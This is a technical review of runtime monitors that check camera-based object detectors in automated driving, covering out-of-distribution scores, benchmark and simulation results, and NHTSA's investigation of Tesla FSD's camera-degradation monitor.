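Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors are usually based on the idea that networks do well on data like their training data and worse on other data. Such a monitor needs a number that grows as the input becomes less like the training data. Safety authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency call for these monitors, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies them to camera-based aircraft landing.

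One option is distance. The network turns each image into a list of features z, and the monitor compares that list with those of the training images. If μ is the average list and Σ describes how the features vary together, the Mahalanobis distance is

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

If a single feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a distance of 3. With several features, the distance is also large when the combination of values is rare, even if each value is ordinary. A simpler variant measures the distance to, say, the fifth-nearest training image.

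Another option uses the raw class scores that a network computes before it converts them into probabilities. For raw scores s₁ to s_K, the energy score is

log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)),

with the sign chosen so that a low value means unfamiliar. Suppose one image gets raw scores of 8, 1 and 0, and another gets 1, −6 and −7. Only the differences between raw scores affect the probabilities, so both images have a top probability of 99.9%. But the energy scores are 8.0 and 1.0, and the monitor can flag the second image.

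The activation-range monitor by Hashemi and colleagues sets each neuron's normal range at its mean activation over 500 training images, plus or minus about two standard deviations. Their earlier monitor for image classifiers kept separate ranges for each class of object. They sensibly dropped the per-class ranges for the detector, because a pedestrian fills only a small part of a street scene and most neurons respond to something else. For the same reason, a missed pedestrian hardly changes the number of neurons outside their normal range.

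### Unfamiliar input and missed objects

An input can be new or familiar, and the detector can be right or wrong about it, so there are four cases. The winter clothes and the dog in this table are examples from the survey by Ferreira and colleagues. The counts are invented and add up to 10,000 frames.

| | Detector finds everything | Detector misses an object |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A pedestrian crossing a city street by day (9,310 frames) | A child half hidden by a parked car on the same street (190 frames) |
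| Novel input | A pedestrian in a winter coat, when the training images were all taken in summer (400 frames) | A dog crossing the road, when the detector has no class for dogs (100 frames) |

In this example, the detector is ten times as likely to miss something in a novel frame as in a familiar one (20% against 2%). Even so, a monitor that flagged every novel frame and no others would catch only 100 of the 290 frames with a miss, or 34%, and four out of five of its alarms would be false.

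Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue on these grounds that engineers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. They also object that nobody can say exactly when an image becomes novel. When they brightened the test images for a ten-class image classifier in three steps, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. A monitor that rejected every image from the first step as novel would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one, and one that accepted them all as familiar would let through wrong answers on about a fifth of them. Asking people to label which images are strange doesn't solve this problem, because images that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for a network.

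They then simulated a perfect novelty detector, which was easy because they knew which collection each image came from. They used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks for each. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, which the classifier can't get right, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of all errors in the median test. The rest were errors on familiar images. In tests with deliberate attacks or changes such as blur and brightness, it caught a smaller share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

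Even the 93% probably overstates the method's performance, because the figure depends on the share of unfamiliar images in the test. If a classifier is 93.7% accurate on familiar images and half of the test images show new classes, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the classifier's errors. If only 1% of the images show new classes, which seems closer to ordinary driving, the detector catches 14%.

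Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that ranking them by novelty detection gave a different order from ranking them by error detection, so the best novelty detector may not be the best monitor. Engineers normally fit a monitor to all the training images, including those that the network misclassifies, so the monitor treats some errors as normal. Guérin and colleagues suggested leaving those images out, which raised one monitor's average recall from 75% to 77% with no visible loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also takes the view that a good monitor rejects wrong answers, whether or not the input is familiar.

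All of this concerns classifiers, which have to name one object. A detector that labels an overturned lorry as a car still gives the planner something to avoid, so novelty is probably an even less reliable sign of danger for a detector than for a classifier.

### Three monitors on 79 sets of images

Real monitors are also far from perfect at recognising novelty. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 sets of images, using a small classifier for traffic signs or everyday objects. ALOOC reconstructs the image and raises an alarm if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. Outside-the-Box checks whether the classifier's activations fall within expected ranges, and ODIN adjusts the classifier's confidence and checks whether it is too low.

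With German traffic signs as the familiar images and Belgian signs as the new ones, the results were:

| Monitor | False alarms on familiar signs | New signs overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| ALOOC | 50% | 49% |
| Outside-the-Box | 61% | 11% |
| ODIN | 99% | 0% |

ALOOC did no better than chance here, and ODIN rejected almost everything. Overall, the study found that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one, and the differences between the three weren't statistically significant. The monitors also made the sign classifier perform worse on familiar images. On a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means guessing, it scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor that could cancel its answers.

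ALOOC's results in bad weather varied with both the type of weather and the type of image. With heavy snow added to images of traffic signs, it caught 71% of the altered images and raised no false alarms. With dense fog, it also caught 71%, but it raised false alarms on 93% of the clear images. On images of everyday objects, its false alarm rate was higher in the snow test (42%) than in the fog test (3%). Testing only snow on traffic signs would have missed these false alarms.

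Individual figures may be unreliable. In one test, two monitors that flagged most of the images have precisions of 82% and 17%, which can't both be right for the same set. The classifier was also very small by current standards, and Ferreira and colleagues had to choose some alarm thresholds that the monitors' inventors hadn't specified. A better threshold might have improved ODIN's poor results. But engineers would face the same problem with a real car, because they have to set the threshold before the car encounters unfamiliar images.

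### Comparing the detector with a general vision model

Zimmermann and colleagues follow the advice to target errors. Their monitor, KGFP (knowledge-guided failure prediction), estimates whether YOLOv8 has missed a person, using DINO, the general-purpose vision network, as a second check.

YOLOv8 produces internal features at three scales, for small, medium and large objects. KGFP combines them, lets them draw on DINO's description of the whole image, and condenses the result into a list of 64 numbers, a. A separate network condenses DINO's description into another 64 numbers, b. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

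s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. KGFP accepts an image if the score is above 0.843 (an angle of less than about 32.5°). Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly at right angles, so their score is close to 0. If a strange image makes either network produce nonsense, KGFP should therefore raise an alarm, which is the right default for a safety function.

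The monitor was trained on about 58,000 COCO photographs that contained people. A photograph was labelled "unsafe" if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. YOLOv8 had been trained on the same photographs, so it probably missed fewer people in them than it would in new ones.

In the test, KGFP rejected some images and left YOLOv8's detections in the others unchanged. On 2,693 new COCO photographs with 10,777 people, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of those in the images that KGFP accepted. KGFP was set to a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that it rejected 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 found everybody, not 5% of all images.

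Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how many images KGFP rejected, but the two recall figures set a limit. Let A be the share of all people who appear in accepted images. YOLOv8 can't have found more people in the accepted images than in the whole set, so

0.845 A ≤ 0.643, or A ≤ 0.76.

At least 24% of the people were therefore in rejected images. YOLOv8 missed 35.7% of all people, and at most 0.155 × 0.76 ≈ 11.8% of all people were both missed and in an accepted image. So at least two thirds of the missed people were in images that set off an alarm, which is good recall for an introspection monitor.

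Some of this may come from rejecting images of crowds. An image with fifteen people is much more likely to contain a miss than an image with one, and the earlier results on KITTI showed that simply counting boxes can work fairly well. The comparisons don't include a monitor that only counts people.

The results on unfamiliar images use COCO-O, which has one set of weather images and five sets of artistic ones. KGFP used the same threshold as on ordinary photographs. The table gives YOLOv8's recall on people, in per cent, without a gate and with each of three gates. The nearest-neighbour gate uses the distance to training images. ViM measures how much of an image's features lies outside the directions in which the training features mostly vary.

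| Images | No gate | Nearest neighbour | ViM | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 84.5 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 71.4 |
| Crafts and toys | 31.5 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 37.0 |
| Paintings | 29.7 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 36.2 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 29.5 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 14.3 | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.9 |

The gate added only 5 percentage points of recall in bad weather, compared with 20 on familiar images. Recall in bad weather was 71.4% with the gate, close to the result on ordinary photographs, but YOLOv8 alone already reached 66.1%. In the cartoons that KGFP accepted as safe, YOLOv8 had missed four out of five people. The paper's conclusion gives recall as about 85% on both familiar and new kinds of images, but the average over the six unfamiliar sets in its table is 34.2%.

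The AUROC results show a similar but less dramatic pattern. KGFP scores 0.929 on ordinary photographs and averages 0.803 over the unfamiliar sets. The nearest-neighbour method scores 0.543 and 0.689, so it is close to guessing on ordinary photographs and does better on unfamiliar ones. This is consistent with the method detecting novelty, which only sometimes coincides with a missed object.

The difference can't all be credited to DINO, because KGFP was trained on labelled misses, while the other two gates in the table were trained only on images without misses. A fairer comparison is a network trained on the same labels using only DINO's features, which reached 69.1% on ordinary photographs. There is no result for a network trained on those labels using only YOLOv8's features, so we can't tell how much adding DINO contributes. The angle seems to matter little, since replacing it with an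 ordinary trained output layer gave 83.7% on ordinary photographs and the same 34.2% on the unfamiliar sets.

None of these are driving scenes, and the test doesn't include stopping distances, lidar or sequences of frames. A missed face in the back row of a group photograph counts as much as a missed pedestrian in the road would. The car would also have to run DINO as well as the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues expect this to add significant overhead, but they haven't measured the delay.

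### What success on a list of shifts supports

A benchmark of unseen conditions covers only the conditions its designers chose. COCO-O has six, and the benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues uses 19 kinds of image change, plus new classes and deliberate attacks. Good results on such a benchmark show that a monitor transfers to the conditions tested, but concluding that it transfers to all conditions requires further argument.

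Suppose a monitor works in six conditions drawn at random from all those a car might meet. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of conditions in which it fails is still 39%, because 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 conditions without a failure. More images of each condition don't lower it, since 10,000 images of fog still count as one condition.

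The lists of test conditions used in real experiments aren't random samples, because researchers choose changes that image software can produce or that they already know cause trouble. Several entries may test nearly the same thing, as fog and low contrast do. No list includes objects that don't exist yet, and the theorems on OOD detection give no guarantee for those objects either.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) write in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that a monitor's test results hold only for the detector and operating conditions used in the test. In their experiments, they assume that the test images represent the conditions of use, but say this assumption would need strong justification in practice.

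Experiments can still be informative without covering every case. If a monitor gives consistent results under changes that have little in common, its success is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them. KGFP, for example, raised recall on all six unfamiliar sets, by between 2.4 and 6.5 percentage points. A gate that rejected images at random would raise recall on all six only about once in 64 tries. This is decent evidence that the signal carries some information about missed objects in conditions the monitor never trained on.

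This evidence supports only the modest claim that a monitor provides some information in new conditions. The accepted cartoons and tattoos refute the stronger claim that it catches the misses in those conditions. A failure is also more informative than a success here. ALOOC's good result in snow supports very little given its poor result in fog, because any car in a cold country will meet both.

In a better test, the team that builds a monitor would finalize it and its threshold, and then other people would choose the conditions, ideally from road incidents that happened after the monitor was finished. Zimmermann and colleagues did set the threshold beforehand, but they should also have reported how many images the gate rejected in each set, so that readers could weigh the higher recall against the number of images rejected to achieve it.

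## Whether alarms come in time in simulated driving

A simulated scene, unlike a recording, changes when the car brakes, so engineers can see whether an alarm comes early enough to prevent a crash. The simulator also stores the true position of every object, so nobody has to label them. Engineers can repeat the same crash as often as they like.

Simulators can repeat a scene with a single change. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), a study of models that turn camera images into a driving path, pairs each CARLA scene that contains an obstacle with an identical scene without it, so any difference in the driving must come from the obstacle. With the obstacle present, the planned path ran into it in 58% of scenes at familiar sites and 65% at new ones. The model could still avoid a crash by correcting its path as it got closer, but when it was allowed to replan repeatedly while driving towards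 a stopped vehicle, it did worse than in the single-path test.

To judge an alarm, one needs to know how much warning the car requires. For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, this is the stopping distance divided by the speed:

w = t + v/(2a)

If the delay t is 0.5 s and the deceleration a is 6 m/s², the car needs 1.7 s of warning at 50 km/h and 2.8 s at 100 km/h. If it can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 2.8 s at 50 km/h and 5.1 s at 100 km/h.

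### Fourteen misses in a row

The earlier example of the stopped car and the tracker comes from *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. One missed frame is harmless here because the next detection ends the run of misses. *The missing link* therefore evaluates patterns of errors over a drive instead of single errors.

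*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* calculates a crash rate for a car that drives at 40 km/h, receives ten frames a second and meets a stopped car every 500 m. An estimated 23% of frames contain a relevant miss. The paper's safety argument makes the deliberately cautious assumption that every such miss leads to a crash, which gives one crash about every 2.2 km. No car could meet a sensible safety target on that assumption.

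Treating the misses as independent leads to the opposite error. The chance of fourteen in a row would be 0.23¹⁴, or about one in a billion. But if a miss makes another miss in the next frame more likely, with probability q, the chance is 0.23 × q¹³. The share of missed frames is the same in every row of this table:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of 14 misses in a row | Distance per crash |
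|---|---|---|
| 23% (independent) | 1 in 860 million | 430 million km |
| 50% | 1 in 36,000 | 18,000 km |
| 90% | 1 in 17 | 8.6 km |

Misses tend to cluster. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. The paper proposes that a tracker should estimate, for each object, whether the detector can currently find it. According to the paper, no known probabilistic tracker accounted for the correlation between misses.

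The 23% may be much too high, since a later test in the same 2025 paper found hazardous misses in only about 0.5% of images. But the danger of clustering doesn't depend on the 23%. If the detector never finds one in every 1,000 stopped cars, the vehicle will crash about every 500 km, however well the detector finds the others.

Clustering also makes a monitor's recall harder to interpret. A monitor that catches 50% of the frames with a miss might raise an alarm in half of the frames of every encounter, in which case at least one of the fourteen frames will almost certainly set it off. But it might instead catch every frame in half of the encounters and none in the rest, and then half of the crashes will still happen.

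The monitor in the 2025 paper uses the weather, type of road and time of day, along with the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the image. In the test on recorded images, it caught none of the hazardous misses and raised false alarms in 3% of the images. A neural network with the same inputs caught about 85% of the misses but raised false alarms in 77% of the images. Random alarms caught 40%, with false alarms in 43% of the images. In the paper, the first result counts in the monitor's favour because the monitor rarely interferes with driving. This seems too generous, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would also catch none of the hazardous misses and would interfere even less.

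### Ten staged hazards and a deer

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the LGSVL simulator. In one of their ten scenarios, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck. In another, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary car. Others include two turkeys on the road and an overturned truck, modelled on a crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit one. They varied the time of day and added rain and fog.

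Apollo makes separate object lists from camera, lidar and radar data, then merges them into a fourth. Every 0.3 s, 18 tests checked whether pairs of these lists differed in the number, position or class of objects. The simplest monitor raised an alarm if any test failed. The most elaborate was a factor graph, which uses probabilities learned from labelled samples to find the faults that best explain the test results.

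The simple rule correctly decided whether any list contained a fault 89.1% of the time, and the factor graph 88.5%, a difference of one of the 165 test samples. When the monitors could also compare lists over time, the factor graph rose to 91.4% and the simple rule fell to 85.3%, while the algorithm that looks for the smallest set of faults reached 93.3%. Antonante and colleagues conclude that a simple approach is enough to detect that something is wrong.

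The factor graph is more useful for identifying which part has failed. Without comparisons over time, it identified 67% of the faults that occurred, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. Faults include phantom objects, wrong classes and positions more than 2.5 m off, so these figures don't measure the share of missed objects it catches. The training and test samples also came from the same ten scenarios.

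They tested the warning time in a scenario not used for training, in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera detector missed it, and the factor graph raised an alarm 7.19 s before the collision. At the car's speed of 8.43 m/s (30 km/h), 1.2 s of warning would have been enough by the formula above. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the average warning was 7.54 s, and there were no false alarms.

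The alarm then stopped for a few metres. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but both the lidar and camera detectors missed it, so the lists matched. The alarm returned when the radar detected the deer again. A car that released its brakes whenever the alarm ended would have resumed moving towards the deer. A fallback should therefore continue for a while after the alarm stops.

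The warning was also long in large part because the car was moving slowly. At 8.43 m/s, a car travels about 60 m in 7.19 s. If the first alarm came at the same distance on a motorway, a car at 100 km/h would have 2.2 s of warning but need 2.8 s to brake. Antonante and colleagues compared the warning with the braking time in runs that ended in a collision, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the monitor had controlled the brakes.

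### Does the miss endanger the car?

*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a network called SPARQ that evaluates whether an undetected object makes the planned path dangerous. If it does, SPARQ selects a safer path from several alternatives.

To train SPARQ, the researchers used recorded traffic scenes from Las Vegas and deleted a road user from the list that the planner receives. The planner proposed paths from this incomplete list, and the researchers scored each path in the complete scene using a set of ranked rules. The most important rule was to avoid collisions, followed by staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. SPARQ learned to predict whether the score would be safe, risky or safety-critical.

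On validation scenes, the monitor's accuracy and recall were both 90%, averaged over the three classes. It can assess about 256 paths 42 times a second, while the full calculation it imitates runs about 20 times a second. In the safety-critical class, it caught 92% of the paths, and 72% of its warnings were right. The most cautious alternative assumed that the missed road user might do anything physically possible within a few seconds. It caught 99% of the safety-critical paths, but only 30% of its warnings were right.

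SPARQ relies on another monitor to find the missed road user and supply its position and speed. In the experiment, this information came straight from the recording, so the results don't show how well missed objects would be found. If a real monitor located 80% of dangerous misses and SPARQ then recognised 92% of the resulting paths as dangerous, the car would respond to only about 74% of these misses. Errors in the estimated position would probably reduce this further.

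### Predicting crashes instead of misses

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) presents a system that estimates whether the car will crash in the next three seconds, whatever the cause. The system reads messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules over the last five frames, or a quarter of a second. The researchers connected Apollo to CARLA and let it process simulated sensor data, so Apollo made its own perception errors.

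In the motorway scenarios, six other vehicles cut in, overtook or braked suddenly. In the junction scenarios, five vehicles turned or crossed in front of the car. Training used six hours of simulated driving for each type of scenario. The researchers then set the alarm threshold on separate runs to give a false-alarm rate of 5% of frames.

On the motorway, EvoEye caught 48.9% of the frames that preceded a crash, against 11.1% for the best alternative. At the junction it caught 64.8%, against 35.0% for a rule based on the time to collision. EvoEye's median warning time was 4.2 s on the motorway and 2.8 s at the junction, where the time-to-collision rule gave 1.1 s. Its false-alarm rate on the motorway test runs works out at 7%, somewhat above the target.

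Whole runs give a less favourable picture. These counts follow from the reported precision and recall, and one frame above the threshold counts as an alarm:

| Scenario and target false-alarm rate | Crashes with an alarm | Crash-free runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Motorway, 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Junction, 5% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Junction, 1% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

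At the 5% setting, an alarm on the motorway barely helps predict whether a run will end in a crash. The runs lasted 22 s on average, so a car that braked at the first alarm in each run would have braked needlessly about twice a minute in safe traffic. The junction results at the 1% setting are much better in this respect, but EvoEye gave no alarm before 35 of the 99 crashes there.

The median warning of 4.2 s needs the same caution. EvoEye is meant to predict crashes up to three seconds ahead, and any earlier alarm counts as false in the frame scores. So in at least half of the motorway crashes, the first alarm came at a moment the researchers had labelled as safe. Some of these alarms may have been good early warnings, but 84% of crash-free runs also contain an alarm, so many runs that end in a crash will contain an early one by chance.

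All the figures so far describe EvoEye before it uses its own errors to guide a search for new training scenarios. Training on six more hours of simulated driving chosen this way raised the recall on frames from 48.9% to 56.4% on the motorway and from 64.8% to 75.0% at the junction. The same amount of randomly chosen driving lowered it to 42.6% on the motorway and raised it to 69.5% at the junction. So the choice of scenarios seems to matter, at least within the two types the researchers defined.

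These results don't measure how well EvoEye catches missed objects. Cheng, Briand and Xie don't report how many of the crashes followed a miss, and many probably happened because another driver cut in. If Apollo's detectors miss a car completely, that car is absent from the messages that EvoEye reads. EvoEye could then respond only to indirect signs, such as an object that vanished from those messages within the last quarter of a second.

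### A depth map as a second opinion

The monitor in *FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looks for missed objects by comparing two sets of predictions made from the same camera image. An ordinary detector produces the first set, a list of objects. For the second, a separate network estimates the distance to every pixel, and an edge-finding algorithm outlines anything that stands out from its surroundings. Fuzzy rules, which use grades such as "low" and "medium" instead of a sharp cutoff, then convert the disagreement between the two sets into a collision risk.

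On recorded scenes with dense traffic, the depth method found this share of the objects that the detector had missed:

| Condition | Misses found by the depth method |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 382 of 1,279 (30%) |
| Rare objects | 521 of 1,253 (42%) |
| Added image noise | 651 of 1,381 (47%) |
| Added rain | 376 of 922 (41%) |
| Added snow | 423 of 1,211 (35%) |
| Night | 149 of 495 (30%) |

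The method holds up fairly well on the altered images, perhaps because estimating distance doesn't require recognising the object. But in every condition it failed to catch most misses, and the results don't include the number of false alarms.

Liao and colleagues then connected the monitor to the brakes of a simulated car that parks itself. They added poor light, bad weather and rare objects, including a cow, which was not in the detector's training data. The car slowed down whenever the estimated risk exceeded 0.5, and it avoided more than 80% of the collisions.

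The monitor prevented four out of five crashes, despite finding fewer than half of the misses in a separate test. The two tests used different scenes, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is probably partly because a slow car gives the monitor many chances to detect an object. If each frame had an independent 30% chance of setting off an alarm, ten frames would produce at least one alarm 97% of the time. Objects also become easier to outline as they get closer. A faster car would have fewer frames and need to detect the object from farther away. The paper doesn't give the number of runs or say how often the car slowed down for nothing, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how well the monitor works, even in car parks.

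### What staged tests leave out

Simulated sensor data differ from real data, and even a single artificial vehicle can distort a test. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, the researchers worried that their model might be reacting to the way the simulator drew an inserted car, so they ran a stricter test. They used a car that was already in the recorded scene and changed only whether that car stopped or drove on.

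Injected faults are a more serious problem for judging monitors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tests a safety layer in CARLA with a parked obstacle, no other traffic, clear weather, daylight and a good road. The researchers inject the faults, which makes the test repeatable. A failure under these conditions would be informative. But if engineers delete a parked car from the object list on a clear day, the monitor only has to find a car in plain view. A real detector is more likely to miss a car that is half hidden, dark or covered in spray, and the monitor may miss it for the same reasons. Deleting objects by hand removes this link between the two failures, so it tends to overstate the monitor's recall.

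Designers also inject only the faults they have thought of. They may think to delete a pedestrian or shift a box by 3 m, but a real detector might miss only people carrying a large mirror. Antonante and colleagues avoided part of this problem by letting the detector make its own errors, as did Cheng, Briand and Xie. But someone still has to choose the objects and weather, and the simulator has to include them.

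Few of these studies measure needless braking. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) measures it while testing a method for choosing where in an image to run the detector. The method isn't a monitor, but monitors could be evaluated the same way. The car drove 155 CARLA routes three times each with every perception system. The researchers used the simulator's record of the true scene to count the times the car should have braked and didn't, the times it braked hard when the scene didn't require it, and the runs with a preventable collision.

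With these counts, a monitor can't gain an advantage by braking all the time. The new method had the fewest needless hard stops and the fewest missed occasions to brake, so reducing one kind of error doesn't always increase the other. However, the routes never required the car to steer around another road user, and the researchers say they measured braking behaviour, not driving safety.

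## What investigations, recalls and crash records show

Detection failures on public roads are unplanned. If a crash follows one, investigators can sometimes reconstruct what the car detected and whether a monitor raised an alarm. But most of these records begin with a crash, so they contain many more monitor failures than successes.

### A monitor for cameras that can't see

The most relevant investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras. Despite its name, FSD is driver assistance that Tesla classes as Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road at all times and take over when necessary.

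When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added what the US road-safety regulator calls a degradation detection system. This monitor is meant to warn the driver when something such as glare, fog or dust keeps the cameras from seeing properly. It doesn't check for objects that FSD has missed, so even a perfect version would give no warning if FSD missed a lorry on a clear day.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. At first, NHTSA was asking whether FSD reacts appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed the alleged defect to the monitor, which may fail to detect that the cameras are impaired and fail to warn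 the driver.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. This is the second stage of a defect investigation, and NHTSA can end it by closing the case or seeking a recall. So far, NHTSA has published concerns but has not found that the cars are defective.

### Nine crashes and a late alarm

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the second stage of the investigation, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the monitor detected nothing or warned the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle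 ahead in its path or had never detected it.

Both the detector and the monitor therefore failed in the additional crashes. A shared cause is plausible, because glare that hides a car from the detector may also produce an image that the monitor classifies as normal. But NHTSA hasn't published how the monitor works, so this explanation is a guess.

An alarm just before impact is nearly useless to a human driver. Suppose a driver takes 2.5 s to notice an alert, look up and brake, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². At 100 km/h, the car travels about 69 m before the brakes act and another 64 m before it stops, about 134 m in all. If fog limits the view to 80 m, an alarm that sounds only when a stopped car comes into view is too late. The monitor has to respond to the fog itself, before any object is visible.

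According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 2024 update changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who isn't looking at the screen could easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of how it affected drivers' reactions. The agency also says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits.

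Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which doesn't necessarily mean it would have prevented them. Nine crashes are too few for a good estimate of the share that the update might affect. Even if they were a random sample, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 7% and 70%.

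Three out of nine is also not the updated monitor's recall, because the sample contains only crashes and leaves out every occasion on which the old monitor warned the driver in time. The crashes are therefore consistent with very different values of recall. If the update caught a third of the dangerous episodes that the old version missed, recall would rise to about 87% if the old version had caught 80% of all dangerous episodes, but only to about 47% if it had caught 20%.

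Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes these gaps could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

### Tesla's position and the missing numbers

Tesla's main position is that FSD requires an attentive driver. In a footnote on its website, the company says that FSD needs active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also announced "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA cites the call in the summary that closed the first stage of the investigation. In March 2026, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had deployed the updated monitor or which cars had it. Processing glare better wouldn't necessarily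 help in fog or dust, which block light before it reaches the camera.

Tesla's public statements have been less cautious than its footnote. When somebody posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA quotes this and 14 other examples in its July letter and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. A driver who believes that FSD can handle fog has less reason to watch for an alert from the monitor.

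The same letter is close to a specification for evaluating a monitor. It covers the original version, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe, and a newer version, Vision Failsafe Ranker.

| What NHTSA asked for | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| Counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and missed cases | Recall and false-alarm rate |
| The alarm threshold and any changes to it | Whether Tesla traded recall for fewer false alarms |
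| Numbers of training and test examples with fog, glare and dust | Whether these conditions were rare or absent in development |
| Time from the first sign of an obstruction to its recognition, and from there to an alert | Whether the driver gets enough warning |
| Conditions that the system can't recognise | Gaps that Tesla already knows about |
| Monthly mileage in each driving mode | How often the crashes occur per mile |

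NHTSA has also asked about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes made the monitor miss more real cases. It has requested the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

The answers may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of an earlier submission secret permanently, including its analysis of how effective FSD is, because competitors could use them. A later reply has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Companies commonly request commercial secrecy and the law allows for it, but it prevents outsiders from checking Tesla's analysis of the nine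 crashes.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about individual crashes, driver alerts and the reduction of false alarms. Tesla didn't ask for more time to supply the counts of correct and false alarms.

The investigation was still open in October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) listed the March upgrade as its latest step. Sözcü's *Tesla'nın sevilen özelliğine yasak geliyor* (2026) reports that Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD, with a redesigned neural network, in the United States on 21 November 2026. Tesla claims that this version copes with critical situations 25 times better, but that figure doesn't measure the monitor's performance. A monitor can become less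 useful when engineers retrain the system it checks, as in the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, so NHTSA would need new counts for version 15.

### A miss or a poor response?

A car can also hit something that it has detected, and a monitor that looks for missed objects can't help in that case. Recalls of robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, include both kinds of failure. In a recall, a company notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and offers a remedy, which for robotaxis is usually a software update.

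One of Waymo's 2026 recalls clearly involved a poor response, since the software recognised a flooded road and drove on anyway. A monitor that compared the car's description of the road with lidar data might have confirmed the water ahead, but the car would still have entered it. The car lacked an adequate rule for responding to standing water. A monitor of the planned path could apply such a rule, but only if someone had anticipated floods.

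Another Waymo recall from the same year concerns construction zones, and the company lists failure to recognise the zone as one possible cause. That would be a perception error, but a broader one than missing an object. A car may detect every cone and barrier without recognising that together they close the lane. A second-source monitor would then find no missing objects.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its vehicles in 2026 because their software didn't handle heavy smoke properly. Smoke can hide a fire engine from cameras and lidar. A car can also detect the smoke itself but treat it wrongly, for instance as a solid obstacle or as nothing at all. Without a log of what the detectors reported, investigators can't tell from the car's behaviour which of these failures happened.

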